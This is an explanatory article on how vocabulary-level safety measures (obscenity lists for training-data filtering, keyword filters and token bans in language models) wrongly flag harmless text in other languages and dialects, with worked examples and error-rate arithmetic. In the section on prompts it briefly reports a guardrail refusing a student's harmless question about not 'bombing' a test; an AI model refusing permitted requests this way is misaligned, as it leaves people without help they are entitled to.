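# How word lists and token bans meant for safety harm benign text in other languages and dialects

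## What are vocabulary-level safety interventions, and how are their errors counted?

Many systems that screen text for harm rely solely on vocabulary-level safety interventions, which act on particular words, strings or word pieces, whatever they mean in context. Examples include a list of obscenities used to remove web pages from a language model's training data, a ban on certain words in the model's output, and a lexicon used to flag social media posts as toxic. These measures cost little to run, and anyone who has the list can inspect it. Their characteristic error is to catch harmless text, because the same letters may spell an insult in one language and a place name or an ordinary adjective in another.

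This mistake seems to have affected Bitche, a French town of about 5,000 people near the German border, in 2021. *Life is a Bitche for French town after Facebook page removed* (Holroyd, 2021) reports that Facebook took down the town's official page on 19 March and restored it on 13 April. The town appealed and meanwhile opened a substitute page under its postcode, "Mairie 57230". Nearby Rohrbach-lès-Bitche dropped the second half of its name from its page as a precaution. Facebook blamed an incorrect analysis by its systems but did not say what they had matched. It is natural to assume, but not confirmed, that the systems took the name for an English insult.

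In 2000 a Canadian television report found that web-filtering software was blocking the whole site of the Montreal Urban Community, whose domain name was its French acronym, CUM. In 2008 a visitor to Whakatāne, New Zealand, told the NZ Herald that the district council's wireless service let him search for "fish and chips" but not for "Whakatane fish and chips". The name is Māori, and its *wh* sounds like an *f*. A council spokesman explained in RNZ's *Whakatane censored in cyberspace over F-word* (2008) that the American filter analysed the sound of whatever people typed. The council's remedy was an exception list, a set of words that override the filter.

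This is usually called the Scunthorpe problem, after a town in the north of England. Letters two to five of the name spell an English obscenity, and in 1996 the internet provider AOL rejected the name when people tried to sign up with it. AOL first responded by renaming the town in its own system, according to the newsletter Tedium (2016). Language Log's *Taboo toponymy*, a post on a linguists' blog, attributes the error to searching for the string anywhere in the text, which is much more dangerous than searching for whole words. The case that gave the problem its name involved only English, since an English word list blocked an English place name.

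### Tokens, subwords and word lists

A word list works on strings of characters, while a language model reads and writes tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a byte. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token that is only part of a word is called a subword, and the same subword can appear in many words and languages.

Tokenizers learn their vocabularies from sample text. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) describe using byte-pair encoding, a common method, to build a tokenizer for ELMOD, a small German and English model from the Fraunhofer research institute. The method starts from the smallest units, such as single characters. It joins the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in the sample into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.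 Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. Because both languages share one vocabulary, a piece added because it is common in English text can also form part of German words.

A list of strings and a list of tokens can therefore fail on different texts. If a tokenizer splits *Scunthorpe* into *Sc*, *unth* and *orpe*, a character search finds the obscenity in it, but a search for the obscenity as a token does not. A ban on a short subword affects every word that the model spells with it, including words the ban was not meant to cover.

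The lists vary a good deal. According to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), Weaponized Words, a lexicon of slurs and curses, covers more than 137 languages and has entries of one to three words. The "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which developers of language models have used heavily, has entries of up to five words. Its English version apparently comes from Shutterstock, the stock-image company. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) counts 403 words in it and quotes the company as saying that it used the list to filter autocomplete results and recommendations, and chose entries by asking "What wouldn't we want to *suggest* that people look at?" That test is sensible for a search box, but the list was not written to decide whether a language model should ever learn from a page containing one of its words.

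### Where these measures act

Developers can apply a word list before a model exists, while it is writing, or to the text that people send.

The best-documented example in training data is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of English web pages. Its makers dropped every page that contained any entry from the "Dirty, Naughty" list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published versions of the corpus with and without this step. The filter removed about 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but about 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The discarded pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept. A rule that drops a page for a single match tends to remove longer pages, because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

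Developers still use word lists to filter training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxic keyword dictionaries as a popular way to do this, and Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, include rule-based filters among the eight strategies they drew from 55 technical reports. Some developers have softened the rule. Gold and colleagues remove a text only if more than 0.5% of its words are on the list, so a page of 1,000 words can contain five listed words. But they use the German and English lists together, which can cause another kind of error, because the German adjective *dick* ("thick") is spelled like an English vulgarity.

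Other pipelines search a page's web address instead of its text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes removing documents whose addresses contain banned words or subwords. This removed roughly 1% of a pool of 252.6 billion documents, or about 2.5 billion. *FLUX* (2026) describes three lists for filtering addresses. A word on the strict list must stand alone between hyphens or full stops, a string on the hard list counts anywhere in the address, and the soft list requires two matches. Addresses provide little context for judging what a word means. Montreal lost its site over three letters that had no surrounding sentence to show they were French.

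While a model generates text, the corresponding measure is a token ban, a rule that sets the probability of chosen tokens or token sequences to zero. At each step the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A token ban sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, so the model has to choose another. If the forbidden tokens together had probability *P*, each remaining token's probability rises from *p*ᵢ to *p*ᵢ / (1 − *P*). For example, a model completing the German sentence "The wall is two metres …" might give *dick* ("thick") a probability of 0.6, *breit* ("wide") 0.2 and all other tokens 0.2 combined. If *dick* is banned because it is an insult in English, the probability of *breit* rises to 0.5, and the most likely sentence gives the wall's width instead of its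 thickness.

Filters can also check output that a model has already produced. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) discusses such filtering in live translation of meetings, where the system may produce an inappropriate word in only some of the target languages. It also reports that in ELITR, a European project on live speech translation, a speaker's name came out as part of the sentence "As for my girl, she is the floor of yours." A word list would have helped little there, because each word in the sentence is harmless on its own.

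The last place these interventions are used is on posts and prompts, where the public notices them. Bitche is an example from a social platform, if the usual explanation is right. For prompts, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the question "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The student is afraid of failing an exam, but a guardrail that reacts to *bomb* may refuse to help.

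### Three kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless text that a safety measure treats as harmful. Vocabulary-level measures produce false positives for at least three reasons.

A cross-language collision is a match between a string targeted in one language and harmless text in another. Sometimes the colliding words are interlingual homographs, or false friends, which share a spelling but differ in meaning, such as *dick* in German and English. The match can also cover only part of a word. The German word *Staatsexamen* (state examination) contains the letters *sex* where the two halves of the compound meet.

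A word can be ambiguous even within one language. The Dutch word *zak* means a bag or a pocket, but it is also an insult. *Fietje* (2024), which documents a Dutch language model, publishes a word list that includes *zak*, and any document containing a listed word was excluded from the training data. Fietje's developer knew that such words have innocent meanings but kept them on the list, because the project was further training an existing model and clean text mattered more than keeping all the text. The developer planned to use a more refined method for later versions.

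Word lists can also flag the ordinary vocabulary of a dialect or community. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reproduces two test sentences containing *queer*, one that uses it as an attack and another that says "We fought hard for queer rights." Many gay people use the word for themselves. A list written by outsiders treats it as a slur, which harms the group the slur was aimed at. Dodge and colleagues found this kind of harm on a large scale in the C4 filter, which disproportionately removed text about LGBTQ+ identities and text in African American English, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak.

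Collisions between languages and ambiguity within a language need different remedies. A filter that correctly identified the language of every page and used only that language's list would avoid most collisions, but it would still remove the Dutch page about a paper bag and the English page about queer rights. Much of the research measures errors from ambiguity and dialect, often within English, so a large number from one of those studies does not show that collisions between languages are common.

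### Two error rates

There are two natural ways to express how often a filter is wrong about harmless text, and they have the same numerator:

false-alarm rate = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts

false discovery rate = harmless texts flagged / all texts flagged

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless text that gets flagged, and the false discovery rate is the share of flagged text that is harmless. Papers use "false positive rate" for both. Sabadin and colleagues use it to mean the false-alarm rate, as does the guardrail paper with the exam question, but elsewhere it means the false discovery rate. The only safe way to tell which is meant is to check whether the denominator is all harmless text or all flagged text.

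The gap between the two can be very large when toxic text is rare. For example, a filter run over 100,000 texts might catch 80% of the toxic ones and flag 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | 2% of texts are toxic | 0.1% of texts are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 2,000 | 100 |
| Toxic texts flagged (80%) | 1,600 | 80 |
| Harmless texts | 98,000 | 99,900 |
| Harmless texts flagged (0.5%) | 490 | about 500 |
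| All texts flagged | 2,090 | about 580 |
| False discovery rate | about 23% | about 86% |

The filter is the same in both columns, and so is its false-alarm rate. Only the supply of toxic text has changed. In general, with a false-alarm rate *f*, a catch rate *r* and a toxic share *t*,

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *t*) / [*f*(1 − *t*) + *rt*]

If two languages on one platform differ in their share of toxic text, their false discovery rates will differ even when their word lists are equally good. A high false discovery rate in one language is therefore a reason to check its list, but not proof that the list is worse.

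An overall false-alarm rate can mislead in the other direction, by hiding a much higher rate in one language. Suppose 980 of the 98,000 harmless texts in the middle column are in a small language whose everyday words match entries on the list, and the filter flags 20% of them, producing 196 false positives. If it flags 294 of the other 97,020, or 0.3%, the total is still 490 and the overall rate is still 0.5%.

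Both denominators were used in a British case from 2003. The Register's *Plaid up in arms as Commons spam filter bans Welsh* (2003) reported complaints from members of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, that the House of Commons e-mail filter was blocking bilingual English and Welsh messages as "inappropriate content". According to the official answer in the parliamentary record, Hansard (2003), the filter had blocked 3,465 of 555,000 e-mails in three weeks, and the helpdesk had received 29 requests to release a blocked message. The answer gave this as less than 1% of the e-mails blocked and about one in 20,000 of those received. The first figure estimates the false discovery rate, and the second is close to a false-alarm rate if nearly all the mail was harmless.

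Both counts are probably too low, because they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and reported. According to the same answer, the filter had not blocked any e-mail for being in Welsh. Even if that is true, a Welsh word could still have matched an entry on an English list. Neither account gives the words that triggered the filter.

Error rates also depend on what counts as one text. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sentences and removes any page with a flagged sentence, a harmless page of 40 sentences has a 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%, chance of being removed. This assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster, since a page about Scunthorpe will mention it more than once. Per-sentence and per-document rates are therefore not comparable, even for the same list.

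Measured error rates also depend on the texts chosen for testing. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four training-data filters, two of them word lists, over English web sentences that mention people's gender or origin, and asked two annotators to judge 500 of the sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This is good evidence that the filters remove a lot of text that people would keep, but it is not an estimate of the false discovery rate for the web at large, because the researchers deliberately over-sampled doubtful sentences, those on which the automated systems disagreed. Since all the sentences are English, the result also provides little evidence about collisions between languages.

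Sabadin and colleagues measured false-alarm rates in eleven languages on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult in order to reject it. A lexicon of offensive words flagged 52.7% of these sentences in English, 13.6% in Polish, 4.3% in Arabic and none in Hindi. The English figure would be far lower on everyday text. On a second set of sentences, which were hateful but contained no slurs or profanity, the lexicon missed 60.7% in English and all of them in Arabic and Hindi. It could not match anything in either Hindi set because the test sentences were in Latin script and its Hindi entries were in the language's own script.

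## Why does a banned word match harmless text in another language?

A banned word can match harmless text in another language only if the same string appears in both languages and someone runs the list over that text. The matching rule affects how often a shared string counts as a match, and whether the text is checked against that list depends on how the system chooses which list to apply.

The simplest matches are interlingual homographs, words that are spelled the same in two languages but have different meanings. Swedish *slut* means "end", Romanian *cum* means "how", and Spanish *rape* means "monkfish". All three spellings are in the English version of the "Dirty, Naughty" list. Such matches can occur even between unrelated languages. Latin-script languages use much the same letters, so short words coincide by chance, and many crude English words are short.

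### Substrings, whole words and tokens

A substring search looks for a banned word's letters anywhere in a text. IFTAS, which publishes guidance for social media moderators, warns that such a filter can blank out the first three letters of "assistance".

Whole-word matching prevents a banned word from matching inside a longer word. Meta's detector ETOX uses it to flag any sentence that contains an entry from the list for its language in Toxicity-200, Meta's set of toxic word lists for 200 languages. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) explains that an entry counts only if it has a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the sentence on each side. ETOX ignores the *ass* in *bass* because it has a *b* on its left.

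The five harmless sentences below test how much this helps across languages. The example filter ignores capital letters and has five entries from the English "Dirty, Naughty" list: *anal*, *cum*, *dick*, *sex* and *slut*.

| Sentence | Meaning | Substring matches | Whole-word matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish: *Filmen börjar klockan sex och tar slut klockan åtta.* | The film starts at six and ends at eight. | *sex*, *slut* | *sex*, *slut* |
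| German: *Das Buch fürs Staatsexamen ist dick.* | The book for the state examination is thick. | *sex*, *dick* | *dick* |
| Romanian: *Cum ajung la gară?* | How do I get to the station? | *cum* | *cum* |
| Turkish: *Cumhuriyet Bayramı 29 Ekim'de.* | Republic Day is on 29 October. | *cum* | none |
| Spanish: *Necesitamos un informe analítico.* | We need an analytical report. | *anal* | none, if the program treats *í* as a letter |

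The substring search flags all five sentences and the whole-word search flags three. We chose these sentences because they collide with the list, so the proportions don't show how often ordinary text is flagged. Whole-word matching avoids flagging *Cumhuriyet* and *Staatsexamen*, where the listed letters are only part of a longer word. It still flags Romanian *cum*, because the harmless word and the listed word are spelled the same. Swedish *sex* is harder still because it means both "six" and "sex". Even a list made for Swedish would have to either keep the word and flag harmless uses such as telling the time, or drop it.

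English-speaking developers can also easily miss substring errors in other languages. A search for *cum* matches the English word *document*, but somebody will quickly notice the error and add the word to a list of exceptions. The Turkish word *cumhuriyet* ("republic") is unlikely to be on that list unless a Turkish speaker complains.

The result of a token search depends on where the tokenizer splits words. A search for the token *Cum* matches *Cumhuriyet* if the tokenizer splits it into *Cum* and *huriyet*, but not if it keeps the word whole. Tokenizers split words from languages that were rare in their sample text into more and shorter pieces, sometimes nearly into single letters, so these words are more likely to contain a short piece that somebody has banned for its meaning in English. Token searches can also match homographs, because the English and the Swedish *slut* can be the same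 token.

| Matching rule | What counts as a match | *ass* in *bass* | *cum* in *Cumhuriyet* | Swedish *slut* | Text without spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substring | The letters occur anywhere | Match | Match | Match | Finds entries, but also strings that straddle two words |
| Whole word | The entry has a space, punctuation or the edge of the text on each side | No match | No match | Match | Misses most entries unless a program splits the words first |
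| Token | A token, or a run of tokens, equals the entry | Match only if the tokenizer cuts off the *b* | Match only if *Cum* is a separate token | Match if the tokenizer keeps the word whole | Depends on where the tokenizer cuts |

### Compounds, endings and accents

A language's grammar affects how often each rule matches harmless text. German often puts a linking *s* between the parts of a compound, as in *Staatsexamen*, so the string *sex* can appear whenever the second part begins with *ex*. English usually puts a space there ("state examination"), so there are fewer joins where a substring search can find a false match.

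A whole-word search can miss a homograph when it takes an ending. German *dick* matches in "the book is thick" (*das Buch ist dick*) but not in "a thick book" (*ein dickes Buch*). The search misses real insults for the same reason, so list makers add inflected forms. The median Toxicity-200 list has 143 entries, while the Czech one has 2,534, largely because Czech words take so many endings. Each added form helps catch abuse but might also mean something else in Slovak or Polish.

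Accented letters can break whole-word matching. *Censored pattern*, a discussion on the support forum for the Discourse forum software, recommends the usual word-boundary marker for English but more careful rules for words that begin or end with an accented letter. This is because some pattern-matching systems, including the standard one in JavaScript, recognise only unaccented letters, digits and the underscore as parts of a word. They treat the *í* in Spanish *analítico* ("analytical") like a space, so the four letters before it look like a complete word. The filter then flags the report in the last row of the first table, even with whole-word matching.

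Other filters remove accents before they search, often to catch people who disguise insults. This turns Spanish *año* ("year") into *ano* ("anus"). Converting text to lowercase can cause similar errors. Turkish has two letters *i*, one with a dot and one without, and the capital of the dotless one is a plain *I*. A Turkish page may have the heading *SIK SORULAN SORULAR* ("frequently asked questions"), where *SIK* is *sık* ("frequently") in capitals. Software that follows English rules converts *SIK* to *sik*, a vulgar word for "penis". Both errors can occur when the list and the text are in the same language, so choosing the right list would not prevent them.

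### Scripts without spaces

Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not normally put spaces between words, so a whole-word search has no boundaries to look for. The recommendation in the Discourse discussion is to search Chinese and Japanese character by character, which brings back all the problems of substring matching.

The Chinese version of the "Dirty, Naughty" list includes the character 性. It can mean "sex", but it also means "nature" or "quality" and forms abstract nouns, much as *-ity* does in English. A search for the single character therefore flags 可能性 ("possibility") and 安全性 ("safety"). Japanese uses the character in the same two ways.

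Longer entries can match across the boundary between two words. The characters 口交 mean "oral sex", but they also occur side by side in 路口交通 ("traffic at the junction"), where 口 ends the word for "junction" and 交 begins the word for "traffic". Similarly, the string "sex" spans the two parts of the German compound *Staatsexamen* ("state examination").

A program that splits text into words can prevent that second error if it splits correctly. NVIDIA's data-filtering software uses external libraries to split Chinese and Japanese, and handles all other languages as it handles English, according to its documentation page *filters.heuristic filter*. Thai and Khmer also run their words together, so a whole-word search that relies on spaces would mostly miss listed words in those languages. Splitting does not help when the word itself is ambiguous. In simplified Chinese, 干 can be a crude verb for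 sex or mean "dry" or "do".

Separating words can be difficult even in languages that put spaces between them. Costa-jussà and colleagues left 27 languages out of their study because cutting text at spaces and punctuation did not reliably separate the words, and a tokenizer did not solve the problem. The 27 include Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese, but also Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, which do put spaces between words. A likely explanation is that many programs do not count the vowel signs of Indian scripts as letters, and so cut words in the middle. A short entry on a word list can then match a fragment of a longer, harmless word.

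Most of these errors occur when the list and the text are in the same language, but characters shared between languages can also cause false matches, as shared Latin letters do. The Japanese word for a pickled plum, 梅干, contains the character 干, so a Chinese list that bans 干 would flag a Japanese recipe containing the word.

### Romanised spelling, names and loanwords

Many people type Hindi, Arabic and other languages in Latin letters, especially on phones. Sabadin and colleagues found that a Hindi lexicon in its own script catches no Hindi typed this way. Adding Latin spellings helps, but it also creates new collisions with harmless words. For example, *lund* is a vulgar romanised Hindi word for "penis", but Lund is also a Swedish city and a common Scandinavian surname.

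Romanised names can also match banned words. The Thai word for "blessing" is usually written *porn* in Latin letters, and it forms part of many Thai names, such as Pornchai and Somporn. A substring search with an English list flags them. Names are particularly hard to handle because they keep their spelling across languages. A news story about a Mr Pornchai contains the same string in English, Swedish or Indonesian, so knowing the story's language does not help.

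Loanwords cause much the same problem as names, but their tone can also change. German borrowed *Shitstorm* from English to mean a wave of outrage online. The word is much milder in German than in English, and newspapers print it freely. A filter that searches for the English obscenity inside longer words would remove ordinary German political reporting that uses the word.

A text can also mix languages. In 2018 a customer of Publix, an American supermarket chain, tried to order a graduation cake online with the Latin words *summa cum laude* ("with highest praise") on it. The website rejected the word *cum*. The customer explained the problem in the special instructions, but the cake still arrived reading "Summa --- Laude". Language identification would not have helped, because the order was in English and the English word list would still have applied.

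A harmless foreign word can also cause a whole page to be removed. Besides applying their word list, the makers of C4 used a language detector to remove pages that were not in English, as Dodge and colleagues describe. Romanian pages were therefore excluded whatever words they contained, and false matches mattered only on English pages that quoted other languages. For example, the word list would remove an English introduction to Romanian if it mentioned "cum", the Romanian word for "how".

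### How a text meets the wrong list

The simplest cause is that an operator applies one list to text in every language. The American filter in Whakatāne did this, and so does a pipeline that merges its German and English lists. Operators may have little choice with usernames, web addresses and search queries, because a word or two rarely contains enough evidence to identify the language. *Slut* on its own, for example, could be an English insult or the Swedish word for "end" in the last caption of a film.

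For longer texts, a system can identify the language first and then choose the list. This works well for large languages but can fail badly for small ones. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained programs to recognise languages by their typical short letter sequences. The programs did very well on clean test sentences. The researchers then ran one on about 100 billion web documents and asked fluent speakers, or speakers of closely related languages, to check samples. For the median language, only 5.5% of the sampled sentences the program had assigned to it were actually in that language.

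A program that identifies languages accurately can still collect mostly wrong pages when the target language is rare, just as false discovery rates rise when toxic text is rare. Caswell and colleagues give an example with 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language. A program that finds 99% of those and mislabels 0.01% of the others collects 9,900 correct pages and about 10 million wrong ones, so less than 0.1% of the collection is in the right language.

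Half of the text labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was actually English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times. The word contains several letter sequences that are very common in Oromo. A toxicity filter that chose its word list by this label would check those English sentences against the Oromo list.

That figure does not mean that programs mislabel most Oromo text. Speakers of small languages are harmed mainly by the opposite mistake, when a program labels their text as a larger language. On the clean test sentences, the program that recognised 212 languages missed about 2.4% of the text in an average language. The rate is probably higher on untidy web text, but Caswell and colleagues noted that no large, realistic test set existed to measure it. They also did not count how many false positives a toxicity list would produce because of these errors.

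Language identification programs have the most trouble telling closely related languages apart. Nigerian Pidgin shares so much vocabulary with English that typical programs often confuse the two, and a Pidgin sentence without a distinctive word such as *wetin* ("what") can easily pass for English. Programs can also confuse short phrases in Spanish and Portuguese. If a program mistook the Portuguese *Feliz ano novo* ("Happy New Year") for Spanish, and the Spanish list contained *ano* ("anus"), the filter would treat the greeting as obscene.

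A language-identification program must also mislabel any language it wasn't trained on, unless it can leave text unlabeled. Most of the text that Caswell and colleagues collected as Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The program had been trained on those two languages only in Cyrillic.

Pages that mix languages cause a different problem, because many pipelines give each page a single language label. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) collected web text in 419 languages for *MADLAD-400* and labelled each document with the language of most of its sentences. If a filter uses such labels to choose a word list, it checks a Swedish quotation on an English page against the English list, even when the language-detection program has correctly identified the quotation as Swedish.

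Checking the language label with a second test does not always help. *FineWeb2* (2025), which documents another large multilingual corpus, describes a filter that looks for stopwords, very common words such as *the* and *of* in English. The filter should have removed English pages that the language detector had labelled as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, but it removed very few. The developers had taken each language's stopwords from its Wikipedia, and the Wikipedias of many smaller languages contained so much English that English words ended up on their lists. Language detectors often learn from Wikipedia too, so both tests may have failed for the same reason. The developers then cleaned the Wikipedia text, for example by dropping articles that their detector labelled as English with more than 70% confidence.

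### Lists translated from English

A bad list can match harmless text even when the text is correctly labelled. Most Toxicity-200 lists began as translations of a list written mostly in American English, to which translators could add about forty items of their own. This method made it possible to cover 200 languages, but it works best where the other language has a word that is crude in the same way and has no other use.

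Often the other language has no equivalent that is only an insult. Suppose an English list contains *bitch* as an insult. The natural French equivalent is *chienne*, which is also the normal word for a female dog. A detector that matches only the string cannot distinguish the two meanings. Similarly, French *chatte*, which Costa-jussà and colleagues found in a faulty translation of an English sentence, is both the word for a female cat and a vulgar word for the female genitals.

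To limit this, Meta gave translators the part of speech and a dictionary definition of the toxic sense, and encouraged them to replace ambiguous words with short phrases. In later versions of the instructions, it also asked them to say when their language had no direct equivalent, because some had tried to translate every entry regardless. These precautions did not always work. Costa-jussà and colleagues excluded Pangasinan, a language of the Philippines, and Igbo, from Nigeria, because too many entries on those languages' lists were toxic only in some contexts.

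Kudugunta and colleagues found this problem when they used the lists to clean sentence pairs for training a translation system. They judged the filters unusable in most cases. In Chinese and Korean the filters removed a lot of pornography, but in most other languages they removed harmless sentences containing words that looked the same as a toxic one. They removed sentences from translations of the Qur'an in Indonesian, Urdu, Tajik, Persian and Norwegian, where the lists contained words such as *kafir* ("unbeliever"), *mercy* and *purity*. Calling someone a *kafir* can be abusive, but the word is ordinary in religious texts. The reason for listing *mercy* is much less clear, and Kudugunta and colleagues do not explain it.

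Most of these matches occur within a single language. The Indonesian list was matching Indonesian text, and the entry itself was at fault, so better language identification would not have helped. *mOSCAR* (2024), a collection of web pages with text and images, uses the same lists but removes a document only if it contains at least two different entries, since a word such as "breast" is often harmless. This protects a page with one ambiguous word, but a page about breastfeeding or a book of scripture may well contain several.

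Meta had built the lists for a narrower purpose, which was to find translations that contained crude words when the original did not. It warned against assuming that the lists would suit content moderation. When used as intended, the detector can compare the translation with the original, and it need not flag the translation if both contain a toxic word. A training-data filter that looks at one document lacks this protection because it has no second text to compare.

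Volunteers can write lists in their own languages, which avoids translation, but the quality is still uneven. Shutterstock invites visitors to add entries to its *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, "particularly in non-English languages", and acknowledges that the choice of words is subjective. *LDNOOBW V2*, an unofficial successor, merges profanity lists from around the web and contains more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its compiler says that native speakers still need to review the entries. Using a merged list to remove text automatically is risky because an ambiguous word is included if it appeared in any one of the sources.

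### Which languages are most exposed?

No study cited here ranks languages by how often their words match English lists, but the way matching works suggests a rough order. Script matters most, because Greek or Russian text in its own alphabet cannot match an English string, except where it includes an occasional Latin-script name or brand. Any language written in Latin script can match, including relatives of English such as Swedish and German and unrelated languages such as Turkish and Indonesian. Languages with many short words should have more false matches when a filter checks whole words, and languages with long compounds should have more when it checks substrings. Romanised Hindi and Arabic can also match, although the same words in their own scripts would not.

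Shared vocabulary is a less reliable sign that a match is harmless, because related words often keep related meanings. A French page with the word *pornographie* may be about pornography. Nigerian Pidgin and Tok Pisin, an English-based language of Papua New Guinea, take much of their vocabulary from English, so their text is easy to mistake for English. But a wrongly flagged word in these languages may be the same word as in English, used differently by another community, so the error may be more like the flagging of African American English than the flagging of the Romanian word for "how".

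Costa-jussà and colleagues provide only weak evidence about collisions with English. They translated English sentences into 164 languages, and ETOX flagged more than 2% of the translations in only six: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. All six use Latin script, but ETOX applied each language's own list, not the English one, and some of the translations really were offensive. The pattern could reflect poor translation or uneven lists.

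Word lists in large languages other than English can also match harmless text in another language. Chuvash, a language of central Russia, is unrelated to Russian but has borrowed heavily from it and shares its alphabet. When Caswell and colleagues kept only sentences in which at least a fifth of the words were known Chuvash words, 3% of the sentences they kept were Chuvash. If a word list cannot separate the two languages even when that is its purpose, a Russian profanity list is likely to match a good deal of Chuvash text.

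## What else is lost when a model is forbidden to produce certain tokens?

A token ban changes a text as the model writes it, so there is no original to restore, unlike when a filter wrongly removes a finished text. The model writes a different word, often in a fluent sentence, and the reader has no sign that a better word was available.

### How a ban changes the next word

A token ban sets the probability of the banned tokens to zero and divides every other token's probability by 1 − *P*, where *P* is the banned tokens' total probability before the ban. Suppose a model is completing the Swedish sentence *Scenen är filmens …* ("The scene is the film's …"), and *slut* is banned because it is on an English word list. For simplicity, each word here is one token.

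| Next word | Probability before the ban | Probability after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| *slut* ("end") | 0.70 | 0 |
| *början* ("beginning") | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |
| *höjdpunkt* ("high point") | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 |

With the token banned, the most likely sentence means the opposite of what the model would have written. The error can spread, because the model bases each new word on the ones it has already written. After calling the scene the beginning of the film, for example, it may go on to describe what happens next.

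The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, shows how much a ban changes the model's predictions. Because the ban raises the probability of every remaining token by the same factor, the divergence is log₂(1 / (1 − *P*)) bits, where *P* is the banned token's original probability. For *P* = 0.70 that is 1.74 bits, and for *P* = 0.001 it is 0.0014 bits. A ban on *slut* therefore changes almost nothing in most English text, where the word is rarely likely, but a good deal in Swedish, where it is an everyday word. The damage would barely show up in tests on mostly English text.

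A ban can also take effect too late. Suppose that, to report that a film has finished, a model starts with *Filmen tog* 60% of the time and writes *Filmen är över* ("The film is over") the other 40%. After *Filmen tog*, it adds *slut* ("The film ended") with a probability of 0.95, so sentences that start that way and avoid *slut* have a total probability of only 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If all sentences with *slut* were discarded, *Filmen tog* would start about 7% of the remaining output (0.03 / 0.43). But the ban does nothing until the model has already written *tog*, so 60% of the sentences still begin that way and have to continue with something unlikely, such as *två timmar* ("The film took two hours"). *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on forcing models to follow a grammar, proves more generally that banning tokens step by step can give different results from ruling out whole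 sentences.

### One token, a sequence or a byte

Few words on a list correspond to exactly one token, so the developer has to decide what to ban. The code in the documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, bans a single-token entry at every step. If an entry has several tokens, the code blocks only the last one, and only when the tokens just before it match the rest of the entry.

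For example, SeamlessM4T, Meta's translation model for speech and text, can split the Catalan word *porqueria* ("filth") into *por*, *quer* and *ia*. A sequence ban blocks *ia* only straight after *por* and *quer*, so the model can still produce words that use those pieces in other combinations. The ban can also block longer words, because the banned sequence can match part of a word. If a tokenizer split German *analytisch* ("analytical") into *an*, *al* and *ytisch*, a ban on *an* followed by *al* would block it.

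A cruder method bans the first token of the word everywhere. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, give the example of *catatonic*. If a tokenizer splits it into *cat* and *atonic*, banning the first piece bans every word that starts with the token *cat*. The same method applied to *porqueria* would ban *por*, a common Spanish and Portuguese preposition.

| Banned piece | Taken from | Harmless words that contain it |
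|---|---|---|
| *por* | Catalan *porqueria* ("filth") | Spanish and Portuguese *por* ("for", "by"), Catalan *por* ("fear"), French *porte* ("door") |
| *ia* | The end of the same word | Italian *storia* ("story"), Polish *historia* ("history"), Indonesian *dia* ("he" or "she") |
| 毛 | Chinese 毛片 ("pornographic film") | Chinese 羊毛 ("wool"), Japanese 毛布 ("blanket") |
| 毛片 | The whole Chinese word | Very few |

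As with token searches, the effect depends on where the tokenizer splits each word, and a common word such as *porte* may well have its own token.

Even a modest list of banned words can break into many tokens. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) describes splitting a list of bad words, with and without a space in front, into 871 different tokens. Some of these tokens are bad only next to certain others, so the method rules out the complete words and leaves the tokens available elsewhere.

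Banning a long token is less risky because it appears in fewer words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of three or more characters in the vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with several later OpenAI models. Their experts classed 773 of them as polluted, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 to adult content. Banning the token for a gambling site's name would hardly affect ordinary users. But some of the polluted tokens also have ordinary uses, such as 免费视频 ("free video") and 青青草, which literally means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app.

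Banning a long token may not achieve much either, because the model can often spell the same phrase with shorter ones. Many tokenizers also have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, and vLLM's code bans the spaced version only if it has the same number of tokens as the unspaced one and starts with a different token. If *slut* takes two tokens at the start of a line but one after a space, the ban misses the word in the middle of a sentence. *GRID* (2026), a paper on generating database queries, notes that two tokens can have identical spellings, so blocking one leaves the other available.

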